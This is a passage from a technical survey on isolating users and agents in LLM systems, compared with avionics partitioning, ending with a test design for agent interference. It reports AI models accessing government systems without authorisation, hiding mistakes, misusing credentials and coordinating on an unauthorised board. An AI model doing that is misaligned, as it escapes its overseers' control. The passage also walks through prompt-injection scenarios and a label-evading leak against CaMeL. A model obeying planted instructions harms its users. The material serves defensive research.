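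When Gu and colleagues sent repeated prompts to an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, the fast responses differed from most of the slow ones by about 0.0001 or less in each number. In theory, reusing a saved calculation changes only the speed of a response, but they suspected that the cache stored its values with fewer digits. All customers shared this model's cache at the time, so one customer's request could have slightly changed another's result as well as how quickly it arrived.

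## Isolation guarantees built around language models

The simplest remedy for the leaks between users that Pirch and colleagues found is to share as little as possible. The harness can give each user a separate context window, memory store, set of credentials and sandbox. The users' agents then share only the model, the server that runs it and any outside services they use. This is the closest agents come to a federated architecture.

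Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, claim that their harness, SEAgent, achieves noninterference between users in this way. Write *C*ᵤ for the context of user *u*, *M*ᵤ for that user's memory, and *y*ᵤ for the tool calls and replies that the agent produces. Their argument is that

*y*ᵤ = *f*(*C*ᵤ, *M*ᵤ)

for a deterministic function *f*. Nothing that belongs to another user appears on the right-hand side, so no other user can affect *y*ᵤ.

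The conclusion follows only if the equation is true, and it is not true on an ordinary model server. Ji and colleagues do not mention the server. The number of other requests in a batch can change a model's answer, so *y*ᵤ also depends on what other users are doing. Batch-invariant routines would remove this dependence for most models. Services also usually choose tokens at random. This does not invalidate the claim if each user's random numbers are independent, but the claim then has to be about probabilities instead of single outputs.

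Tools also leave a gap, because their results enter the context and may come from something that users share. In one of Ji and colleagues' scenarios, a guest leaves a message with a smart-home agent, and the owner later asks the agent to read it. The guest's text is meant to reach the owner's context, so separate memories do not help if it contains an instruction to open the front door. SEAgent handles such cases differently, with policies that block sensitive tool calls after an agent has read unfiltered data.

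Ji and colleagues did not test attacks by one user against another, because they considered the argument sufficient. Even if the argument is correct, a coding mistake that loaded the wrong user's memory would break the isolation, so a test would still be worth running.

### Applications that have to cooperate

Complete separation is impossible when agents need each other's data. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that run applications from different developers, such as an email program and a cloud drive. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads the descriptions and data of all the applications in a single context. IsolateGPT gives each application its own model instance and context, called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, decides which spokes should handle it, and passes messages between them in a fixed format with the user's permission.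 The design assumes that the applications may be malicious but the model and its host are not.

Wu and colleagues reported that IsolateGPT could do everything an unprotected version could on benchmarks from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. It added less than 30 percent to the running time of about three-quarters of requests.

Ji and colleagues got much worse results on API-Bank, a larger benchmark with more realistic tools. On tasks that needed two tools, IsolateGPT made 37 percent of the tool calls correctly, compared with 79 percent for an unprotected agent and 71 percent for SEAgent. It also wrongly flagged 18 percent of these legitimate tasks as attacks. The API-Bank figures are probably the better guide to how much IsolateGPT impairs an agent's work, even though Ji and colleagues were promoting a rival system, because the LangChain tasks were few and simple.

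On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads, IsolateGPT reduced the attack success rate from 39 percent to 0.8 percent. When Ji and colleagues planted instructions in a database that the hub consulted, between 43 and 55 percent of the attacks succeeded. Nothing isolates the hub, although it reads text on behalf of every application and a partitioning analysis would have listed it as a shared resource.

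### Following a supplier's document through an agent

A hub can control which applications exchange messages, but a permitted message may still contain a harmful instruction. Information-flow labels address this by recording where data came from and who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a harness that uses these labels.

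Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise a supplier's proposal and email the summary to her colleague Ben. The supplier has hidden an instruction in the proposal for the agent to email Alice's confidential price list to the supplier.

Each label marks the data as trusted or untrusted and lists the people who may read it. When the harness combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read it. If an ordinary agent obeys the hidden line and fetches the price list, the label on its context changes as follows.

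| Contents of the context | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Request and proposal | Untrusted | Alice, Ben, supplier |
| Request, proposal and price list | Untrusted | Alice, Ben |

The model now proposes emailing the price list to the supplier. The harness cannot trace which words influenced the model, so it gives the proposed call the label of the whole context. It then checks that any action with consequences comes from a trusted context and that every recipient of the data is a permitted reader. The email fails both checks, so the harness blocks it.

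The first rule would also block the email Alice wanted sent to Ben, because the context became untrusted as soon as the agent read the proposal. FIDES avoids this by keeping the proposal out of the main model's context.

1. The harness stores the proposal in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable.
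3. The harness stores the summary in another variable, with the label "untrusted" and the readers Alice, Ben and the supplier.
4. The main model proposes an email to Ben with the second variable as its body.
5. The harness checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient came from a trusted context, and that Ben may read the body. It then inserts the text and sends the email.

The programmer Simon Willison had earlier proposed this division of work between two models. The hidden line now reaches only a model that cannot send anything, but it can still make that model write a false or empty summary. The summary reaches Ben through an authorised channel, so he has to judge it for himself.

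Some tasks require giving the main model information from the document. For example, Alice may ask for a calendar entry to be added only if the supplier requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's reply to yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so eight options carry at most three. A reply this short can't contain an instruction, but the supplier still determines which reply the main model receives.

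Costa and colleagues proved explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents secret data from flowing directly into a public output, but the agent's choice of actions may still reveal information about the secret. If an agent reads a secret price and then visits a public website only when the price is high, anyone who sees the visit and knows this rule can tell that the price is high. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. Their proof treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing.

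### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on an adapted version of AgentDojo with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on.

Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it, so the zero shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. A company labelling its own files would not know in advance which types of data attacks will use.

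CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, also uses two models and labels. Its main model writes a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking labels. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 user tasks. The table compares their results with those of Costa and colleagues on the same suite, both without attacks.

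| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |

The agents used different models and policies, so the table is more useful for seeing how much the checks hindered each agent than for ranking them. The uncertainty is also large because there were only 16 tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for CaMeL with its checks on extends almost 27 points either way.

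Turning on the checks reduced task completion less for FIDES than for the ordinary agent because FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main context. Without the checks, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A better model, OpenAI's o1, reduced this problem, and FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with it, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o.

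Other failures were by design. In several banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. Once the agent has read the file, the harness treats its context as untrusted and blocks the payment.

### How a secret escaped CaMeL's labels

There is no proof that CaMeL's labels catch every flow, and Garby and colleagues found some that the labels miss. In one example, an attacker wants to know whether a customer's bank balance is above some limit. A program that emailed the attacker only when the balance was high would fail, because CaMeL labels the decision as secret. The attacker can avoid this with two extra variables, *t* and *rich*, which both start as true and public.

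| Step | Balance above the limit | Balance below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the limit, set *t* to false | *t* is false and secret | *t* is true and public |
| If *t* is true, set *rich* to false | *rich* is true and public | *rich* is false and public |
| If *rich* is true, email the attacker | Email sent | No email |

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in the second step. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so *rich* stays public even though its value reveals the secret. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

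CaMeL also retries a program that fails, and the retry code is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a check blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. A program that can cause repeated attempts could extract a whole secret.

### What the LLMbda theorem proves

To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. A program can send a prompt, receive a reply, run code that the model has written, and start or clear a separate conversation. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. If a secret would determine whether the program adds to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program, which prevents the kind of leak found in CaMeL.

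The main theorem is a form of noninterference. It compares two runs that differ only in data an observer may not see. A model chooses its words at random, so even identical runs can end differently, and the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that the first and second runs end with the visible result *q*. Strict noninterference would require

μ(*q*) = ν(*q*) for every *q*.

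The theorem is weaker because a program may never finish, either because it loops forever or because a failed check stops it. Whether it finishes may depend on the hidden data. A guarantee that permits this difference and no other is called termination-insensitive. Formally, there must be a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*.

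Letting each run finish more often must be enough to make the two runs' results match. In this invented example, the hidden data are a customer's balance and the visible result is yes or no.

| Result | High balance | Low balance | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| No | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Never finishes | 20% | 10% | |

The theorem allows this pair because the ω column adds up to 100 percent. It would rule out a pair in which a high balance gave 70 percent yes and 30 percent no and a low balance gave the reverse, because ω would need at least 70 percent for each answer, or 140 percent in total. If both runs always finish, each answer must have the same probability in both.

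The proof uses a hypothetical second interpreter that skips a calculation as soon as hidden data would control it and returns a dummy value instead. Since this interpreter never uses the hidden data, it gives the same probabilities for both runs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

The proof assistant Lean checked every step of the proof. The theorem covers all programs in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. The interpreter that Garby and colleagues verified is also the program that calls the model, so the harness cannot come to differ from its mathematical description.

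Two of the proof's assumptions matter for shared systems. The proof assumes that each reply comes from a probability distribution that depends only on the conversation so far, which is false if a server lets other customers' requests affect a reply. The calculus also treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas a real agent uses outside tools. The theorem compares results but not the time taken to produce them, so a slow reply could still reveal information.

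When a conversation contains untrusted text, the interpreter labels the reply as untrusted, whatever the reply contains, so the theorem would hold even for a model that obeyed every instruction it read. Garby and colleagues prove that a reply influenced by untrusted text carries that text's label, which lets the harness stop the reply from reaching a protected tool. They do not prove that the text leaves the model's output unchanged.

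### What reclassifying data gives up

Strict labels prevent an agent from paying a bill that arrives by email, because the amount and the account number come from an untrusted source. The LLMbda calculus therefore has an instruction, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. In one example, an agent sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The sender can influence the category but cannot write the subject line.

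A second theorem shows that the guarantee for secrets still holds however a program uses `endorse`. The program does give up the guarantee that untrusted data cannot affect trusted results, at least for the data it endorses.

Garby and colleagues measured this trade-off with an agent called Randori, which writes a program for the user's task, tests it on a simulated bank until it works, and only then runs it on the benchmark's data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with its checks always on, twice CaMeL's rate. With two other models, it completed 75 and 65 percent when it could use `endorse`, and 63 and 54 percent when it could not.

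Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. About two-thirds of the attacks had little chance of success because they needed tool calls that the program for the user's task would not contain. Both successful attacks were among the other 423. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's program had endorsed the file, so the labels no longer offered any protection.

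The main model decides what to endorse, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops it from endorsing too much. It at least makes this decision before it receives any untrusted text. Engineers write and check the equivalent permissions for an aircraft computer before flight, whereas Randori's model writes new ones for every task.

### Checking the action before it runs

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, puts the boundary at the last moment before a tool runs. The model may read untrusted text and propose anything. A gate in the harness then asks three questions about the proposed action:

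- Did each protected field, such as the recipient of an email, get its value from a source with authority over that field?
- Is the exact effect authorised? For a change to a program's code, for example, the authorisation covers one particular change to one particular version.
- Is there authority for the action to happen now? Each permission works only once, so a document cannot make the agent repeat a payment.

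All three answers must refer to the same action, and any later change to that action cancels the approval. In Alice's case, the agent could take a meeting date from the supplier's proposal once ordinary code had checked that it was a valid date. The agent could not use the proposal to choose the recipient of an email or mark a payment as approved. It could quote the proposal in a message to Ben, but if Ben's agent read the message, the quotation would count as untrusted again. Chains of agents need this rule because text that one harness has handled safely may still be dangerous to the next.

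Santos-Grueiro's gate rejects any field that its policy does not mention, whereas SEAgent by default allows a tool call that matches none of its policies. An ARINC 653 platform works more like the gate, since its memory management unit blocks every address that the tables do not list.

In a test with 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got past the gate, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the harness could not interpret the model's output, 61 because the effect was not authorised, and 35 because the authorised action did not solve the problem. The models themselves were not isolated from untrusted text. In a separate test, they proposed 240 complete actions, of which 45 contained a field with an unauthorised value and 16 were not authorised at all. The gate stopped all of these unauthorised proposals.

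These results depend on the policy, just as partitioning depends on its configuration tables. Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 types of action and found 18 problems in the first versions, nine of them serious. The gate would have enforced those policies as written, including the mistakes.

Santos-Grueiro also describes a way to block untrusted text inside a model. As a model writes each token, it scores the earlier tokens and turns the scores into weights that determine how much it draws on each one. An operator that hosts the model can set the scores of untrusted tokens to minus infinity while the model writes a protected field, which makes their weights zero. This is a little like a memory management unit that blocks reads. However, the untrusted text may already have influenced the tokens after it, so it can still affect the protected field indirectly.

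The strictest version avoids this by writing each protected field in a fresh, unbatched calculation whose prompt never contained the untrusted text. Customers of a commercial model service cannot see or change its internal scores, so they can control only what they send. Santos-Grueiro does not claim complete noninterference inside the model for either arrangement.

### Whether operating-system isolation carries over

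Pirch and colleagues argue that operating-system security is the right framework for agents. In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user, the harness is the kernel and tools are system calls. They expect established techniques to fix many of the weaknesses they found, though they consider some of what agents do "insecure by design". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts more weight on the model's own weakness, and doubts that a model can reliably separate instructions from data. Jing and colleagues similarly argue that later safeguards start from a weak position if an agent cannot consistently tell the two apart.

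The two positions are largely compatible. FIDES, LLMbda and Santos-Grueiro's gate assume that the model may fail to recognise an attack and limit what happens next, much as an operating system doesn't rely on programs to behave well. The positions conflict over tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, because the harness must then either let untrusted text influence an action or refuse the task.

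Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent finds. It did in 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks, but in 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of those in the Slack messaging service. Operating-system methods therefore suit office and travel tasks much better, at least in this benchmark. Nobody has published a similar count for the tasks people give agents in daily use.

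Untrusted data can cause harm even when the sequence of actions is fixed. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask CaMeL to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that replaced the daughter's ID with a different one, so CaMeL gave the wrong person access.

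The attacker never changed the plan. The false ID arrived through a channel the owner had told the agent to use, so the receiver has to check it, as on an aircraft. A smart-home harness could compare the ID with a list of family members the owner had entered beforehand, and ask the owner about any ID not on it.

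## Isolation failures in aircraft and AI services in use

Engineers prove and test isolation against particular threats, such as a stray write or an application that overruns its time window, but systems in service can also fail in ways nobody thought to test. When an aircraft has an unsafe fault, the authorities publish an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must follow to keep flying it. For AI services, the main public records are operators' accounts and press reports.

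### Two airliners that needed regular restarts

Two directives concern shared computers that could fail if an aircraft stayed powered for too long. EASA issued one for the Airbus A350 in 2017 and revised it in 2019. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) covers all Boeing 787s.

| | Airbus A350 | Boeing 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 149 hours of continuous power | 51 days of continuous power |
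| Fault | Some systems lose contact with the avionics network | The common core may stop checking for out-of-date data |
| Functions exposed | Functions hosted on the shared modules; effects range from loss of a backup to complete loss of a function | Attitude, altitude, airspeed and engine displays; stall and overspeed warnings |
| Basis | Failures that airlines had reported in service | A report from Boeing that the failure could happen |
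| Remedy | Power off and on at least every 149 hours; later, new module software | Power off and on repeatedly, as an interim measure |

On the A350, restarting the aircraft reset an internal timer. EASA does not give the timer's size or rate, but the limit matches a 32-bit counter that advances eight times per millisecond:

2³² × 0.000125 seconds = 536,871 seconds, or 149.1 hours.

Airbus fixed the fault with new software for two kinds of shared module, and airlines that install it can stop the regular restarts. EASA also issued a directive for the A380 that describes the same fault and the same 149-hour limit, so one weakness in a shared design affected two types of aircraft.

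Nothing in the A350 directive suggests that one application breached another's partition. A shared service that the partitions relied on had failed. The failure depended on how long the aircraft had been powered on, not on what any application did, and Airbus repaired the modules' own software.

The same is true of the 787, though the fault is less direct. The aircraft's common data network carries all its flight-critical data, and a monitoring function in the common core detects data that are too old to use. If that function stopped without warning and a network switch then failed, the displays could present old data as current. Both pilots might see the same wrong altitude, so comparing their main displays would not reveal the error. Receivers are supposed to protect themselves against bad messages, but here they relied on a check the platform provided and could all lose it at once.

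According to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), there were 961 of these aircraft worldwide, and no existing rule required a restart within 51 days. The notification also gives the limit as 1,000 hours, which is less than 42 days, so the two figures cannot both be exact. The FAA skipped the usual public consultation because it considered the danger urgent. It estimated that each restart would take one hour of work and cost $85.

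A platform with either fault could still satisfy the Alternative Gold Standard, which rules out interference between applications but does not require the platform to keep working. Replacing an application's neighbours with other software, or with nothing, would not change when the timer ran out, so *B*(*x*, *m*, *n*) would equal *B*(*x*, *m*, *n*′) even though every application lost the service.

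Separate computers would not necessarily have helped, because copies of the same software that start together can also fail together. The FAA (2020) describes an earlier report that all three of the 787's flight control modules might reset at once after 22 days of continuous power. AVweb's *FAA Mandates 787 Electrical Reboots* describes another fault, in which the software in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after the same time (2³¹ ÷ 100 seconds is 248.6 days). The aircraft could then have lost all AC electrical power. The FAA first required regular restarts and then, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), new software.

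Short tests are unlikely to find such faults. Cotroneo and colleagues ran each of their timing experiments for 15 minutes, and the A350's timer would have needed almost 600 times as long to overflow. Engineers can avoid the wait by starting a counter close to its limit, but only if they know that the counter matters. A proof covers runs of any length, but it would miss an overflow if the counter in its model had no upper limit.

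### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user data from a cache. To save time, the library kept a pool of open connections to the cache and reused them for different users. The fault needed a particular sequence of events:

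1. The server asks the cache for the first user's data.
2. The server cancels the request after sending it but before reading the reply, which stays on the connection.
3. The library reuses the connection for a second user's request.
4. That request reads the waiting reply and receives the first user's data.

Usually the leftover data were of the wrong type and the second user got an error message, but if the type matched, the reply looked valid. Di Vito's two applications sharing memory location 1001 had a similar fault, which appeared only if the kernel interrupted one of them at the wrong moment. A test with one user at a time could not have produced the ChatGPT leak, and a test with many users could have missed it if no request stopped at the wrong moment.

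At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused far more cancellations. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active. These included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else, because the recipient would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page. It acknowledged that some cases might have occurred before 20 March.

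OpenAI took the service offline and worked with the library's maintainers on a patch. The repair took several attempts, according to the programming blog selfboot.cn (2023). OpenAI also added a check that data from the cache belong to the user who requested them. This check is a stronger protection than the patch because it does not depend on finding every fault that could mix up replies.

### Asana's tool server in 2025

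Asana sells software that teams use to organise their work. On 1 May 2025 it opened a server that let agents read and use customers' data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. On 4 June, Asana discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that the bug appears to have been there since the launch, which would make the exposure about five weeks long. The users' permissions limited what the bug could reveal.

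Asana said the cause was an error in its own code, not an attack. Lyons reported in The Register that the company did not describe the error in its incident notice. Asana corrected the code, kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand.

Asana did not answer when The Register asked how many customers were affected. UpGuard says Asana notified every customer with a user on the server, so a count of those notices would measure possible exposure, not actual leaks. Nobody has shown that anyone saw another organisation's data. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the data at risk could have included team details, discussions and uploaded files.

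Asana asked customers to check the data they had obtained from the server and delete anything that was not theirs. A person might recognise a stranger's project, but an agent that received it as a tool result might include it in a summary, and the user would have little reason to suspect that it came from another customer.

### Reports of swapped replies from Claude in 2026

On 5 June 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models began returning errors. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026) that some developers had also received replies meant for other users. In one screenshot, Claude was writing an article about sport in Colombia, which had nothing to do with the user's request. The security blog cside reported seeing similar screenshots but did not publish them, because they contained other customers' prompts and outputs.

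Anthropic did not describe the incident as a leak. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* dates the errors from 15:08 to 18:27 UTC and notes that the company's status notice did not mention exposed data. IsDown's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026) lists both the web service and the API as affected. Neither the notice nor the developers' reports establish the cause or how many people were involved, and nothing is known about the fix except that the models recovered.

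The leak is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. An irrelevant reply is weak evidence on its own, because a faulty model can also produce irrelevant text. A stranger's prompt would be much stronger evidence that the service had mixed up two customers, but cside withheld the screenshots, so outsiders cannot examine them.

Other incidents in 2026 came with firmer numbers, but they exposed private data to the public, whereas in the ChatGPT leak one user's request changed what another user received. Tech Times' *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Cybernews found 17.6 million files from the AI service 302.ai in exposed storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs. In the same month, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Meta's agent was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public. An attacker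 can also cross between accounts on purpose, as *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes.

### Faults in models and in ordinary software

The two leaks that operators have explained came from faults in ordinary software, ChatGPT's in a connection pool and Asana's in the code of a tool server. A model that followed every instruction would not have prevented either leak. Engineers already know how to guard against both, by checking who owns the data before releasing it.

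The ChatGPT leak was also a clearer breach of isolation than either aircraft fault, because one user's data reached another user by an unauthorised path. On the 787 and A350, the danger was that functions would lose a shared service or receive old data, not that one application would change another.

Models have caused other kinds of boundary failure. OpenAI apologised to Australia after its models accessed four government agencies in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (International Business Times, 2026) describes further cases caused by the models' own behaviour. In these incidents, agents acted on systems they should not have touched, much as a faulty application might send commands to another application's actuator. An aircraft platform is supposed to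 block such commands whatever the application does, so the access controls around the agents matter as much as the models' judgement.

The ChatGPT and Asana cases do not show that models rarely carry one user's information into another's work. A bug in a connection pool can leave traces in logs, and an operator can identify, patch and describe it. When Yang and colleagues had an agent reuse an earlier user's conventions, the usual result was a plausible wrong answer. In daily work, a user might mistake such an answer for an arithmetic error, and the operator would have no incident to report.

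### What service records can show

A confirmed incident proves that a kind of failure can happen outside a laboratory, and a good account of it helps engineers look for the same fault elsewhere. Confirmed incidents also give a minimum count, but the true number may be much higher, partly because operators decide what to publish. OpenAI's new process, for example, covers behaviour that the company considers unexpected or concerning. According to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana publicly listed its outage under the title "MCP Maintenance", so anyone counting isolation failures from the titles of such notices would have missed it.

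Aviation records are more systematic but still selective. Authorities issue directives only for unsafe conditions, so a supplier could find and repair a minor partition breach without a directive. Two directives about timers are not enough evidence that partition breaches are rarer than failures of shared services.

Users cannot notice some kinds of interference. If batching changes an answer, as it occasionally did in Kadadekar's tests, a customer who sees only that answer has nothing to compare it with. People noticed the ChatGPT leak because they saw unfamiliar titles. OpenAI later improved its logging so that it could detect such leaks itself.

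Even perfect detection would leave a clean record with limited value. If breaches occur at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*). This falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3, so a clean record of *N* hours supports, with 95 percent confidence, only the claim that

*r* < 3 ÷ *N*.

The limit for a catastrophic failure is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and supporting it with service history would take 3 billion flight hours. All 961 Boeing 787s, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would need about 890 years to reach that total. If people noticed only one breach in ten, the fleet would need 8,900 years. Certification therefore relies on analysis and design evidence before an aircraft flies.

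The same calculation usually cannot be done for AI services. An operator would have to publish how many requests ran alongside other users' requests and estimate what fraction of breaches its monitoring would catch. Without both numbers, a year with no reported leaks could mean that interference was very rare, or that it was frequent and nobody noticed.

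## Designing an interference test for agents

Engineers can test an agent against the Alternative Gold Standard by giving it the same tasks several times, changing only its neighbour, and checking whether its behaviour changes. The fault-injection tests on aircraft kernels worked this way. Tests on agents need many more runs, because a model that samples its words at random may handle the same task differently even with no neighbour.

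Suppose a company has a billing agent that pays invoices and a support agent that answers customers' emails. They have separate context windows but share a memory store, a file tool and a model server. The billing agent is under test, and the support agent is its neighbour. The experiment has five arms, one for each state of the neighbour.

| Neighbour | What it does | What the arm could reveal |
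|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing; the engineers also remove its stored data | The billing agent's normal behaviour |
| Idle | Has an account and stored entries but no work | Effects of its mere presence, such as its entries loading into the billing agent's context |
| Busy | Handles legitimate emails as fast as its limits allow | Delays, batch effects and accidental carry-over |
| Faulty | Repeats calls endlessly, saves garbled entries and uses wrong file names | Overwritten files and exhausted quotas |
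| Hostile | Plants text meant to redirect payments | Paths that only an attacker would look for |

A busy neighbour has to load every shared resource. For example, *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) points out that dividing a graphics processor (GPU) in hardware separates its computing units and memory but not its connection to the host computer. A neighbour that only ran calculations would not test that connection. The faulty and hostile arms should also run over several sessions to catch delayed effects like those in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, where saved skills were the most vulnerable kind of stored state.

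### Permitted messages and fixed conditions

The support agent may send refund requests to the billing agent through a queue. These requests are the authorised messages *m*, and they must be the same in every arm, because otherwise a change in the requests might explain a different payment. The test bench therefore delivers one recorded set of requests at fixed times and discards whatever the neighbour sends through the queue. Rushby described stubs that serve the same purpose when an application is tested among empty partitions.

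The shared memory store is harder, because someone has to decide which entries may pass. The benchmark in *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) labels each piece of information by whether it is appropriate for the task and which users may see it. Similar labels could define *m*, and might permit a customer's new address but not the support team's own rule for approving refunds. The designers should assign the labels themselves, since Gupta and colleagues found that even leading models could not reliably restrict information to authorised users.

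Some systems allow users' information to be shared only within limits. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the prompt labels each preference with its owner and lets agents use other users' preferences only as weak hints. Agents still sometimes misapplied them, for instance by following another user's preference for business-class flights. To confirm such cases, the researchers had a model judge each suspected failure three times. Repeating the task without the other user's preferences would give stronger evidence, because a judge can only infer why an agent acted as it did.

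The engineers keep the model version, its settings, the harness, the server and the tasks fixed. Before each run, they restore the same saved files and accounts. They also run the arms in random order so that a gradual change in the server is not mistaken for an effect of the neighbour.

Test runs can interfere with each other. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 ways of deploying agent evaluations. In the default set-up of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, two supposedly separate containers were on the same network. The researchers placed three freshly generated strings in one container and read all three from the other. Disabling the receiving container's network stopped the transfer. In another evaluation, one attempt could overwrite another's files during scoring.

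Agents may find such paths on their own. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation in which the research groups METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board that OpenAI agents used to coordinate. Engineers should therefore try to pass a random string between environments before starting the main test.

### What to record

The test should record the billing agent's final actions, all its tool calls, the data it leaves in storage and the time it takes. The tools' logs are better evidence than the agent's account of what it did. In Wu and colleagues' RogueHandoff-20 benchmark, a protected ledger counts a harmful action only if the agent carried it out. Engineers should also log failed attempts, which may show that a neighbour influenced the agent even though a tool blocked the action.

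An interference test has to measure delay where the agent receives its replies. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference…*, ran a model on a machine also running nginx, a web server. The time per output token rose by 362 percent, but a standard measure of delays in starting work on the GPU rose by only 8 percent. Most of the delay came earlier, while the main processor was preparing the work, so measuring only the GPU would have missed it.

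### Comparing distributions

Suppose that the billing agent, with no neighbour, pays a certain invoice immediately in 70 percent of runs and asks for confirmation in the other 30 percent. Two runs under identical conditions will then differ with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent.

A difference between one run with the neighbour absent and one with it busy is therefore no evidence of interference. The requirement has to be about probabilities:

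*P*(*y* | *x*, *m*, *n*) = *P*(*y* | *x*, *m*, *n*′)

for every outcome *y* and every pair of neighbours *n* and *n*′, where *x* is the task.

Engineers who control the server can sometimes avoid this problem. If they fix the random numbers and use batch-invariant routines, repeated runs with no neighbour should match exactly. Once they confirm this, a single difference in another arm is evidence of interference. But a match applies only to the random numbers used, so they would still need to repeat the test with many sets of them.

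Comparing error rates alone can miss interference, as in this invented result.

| Outcome | Neighbour absent | Neighbour busy |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the right amount immediately | 90% | 80% |
| Asks for confirmation | 8% | 18% |
| Pays the wrong amount | 2% | 2% |

The error rate is the same, but the neighbour has changed the agent's behaviour. One measure of the change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, here (10 + 10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 10 percentage points. It is zero if the distributions are identical and 100 if they have no outcome in common.

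Chance makes this number greater than zero in any real sample. To allow for that, engineers can repeatedly shuffle the labels "absent" and "busy" among the runs of each task and recalculate the measure. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### How many runs

If the true error rate is *p* without the neighbour and *q* with it, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

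(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power). For a rise from 2 to 4 percent, the formula gives

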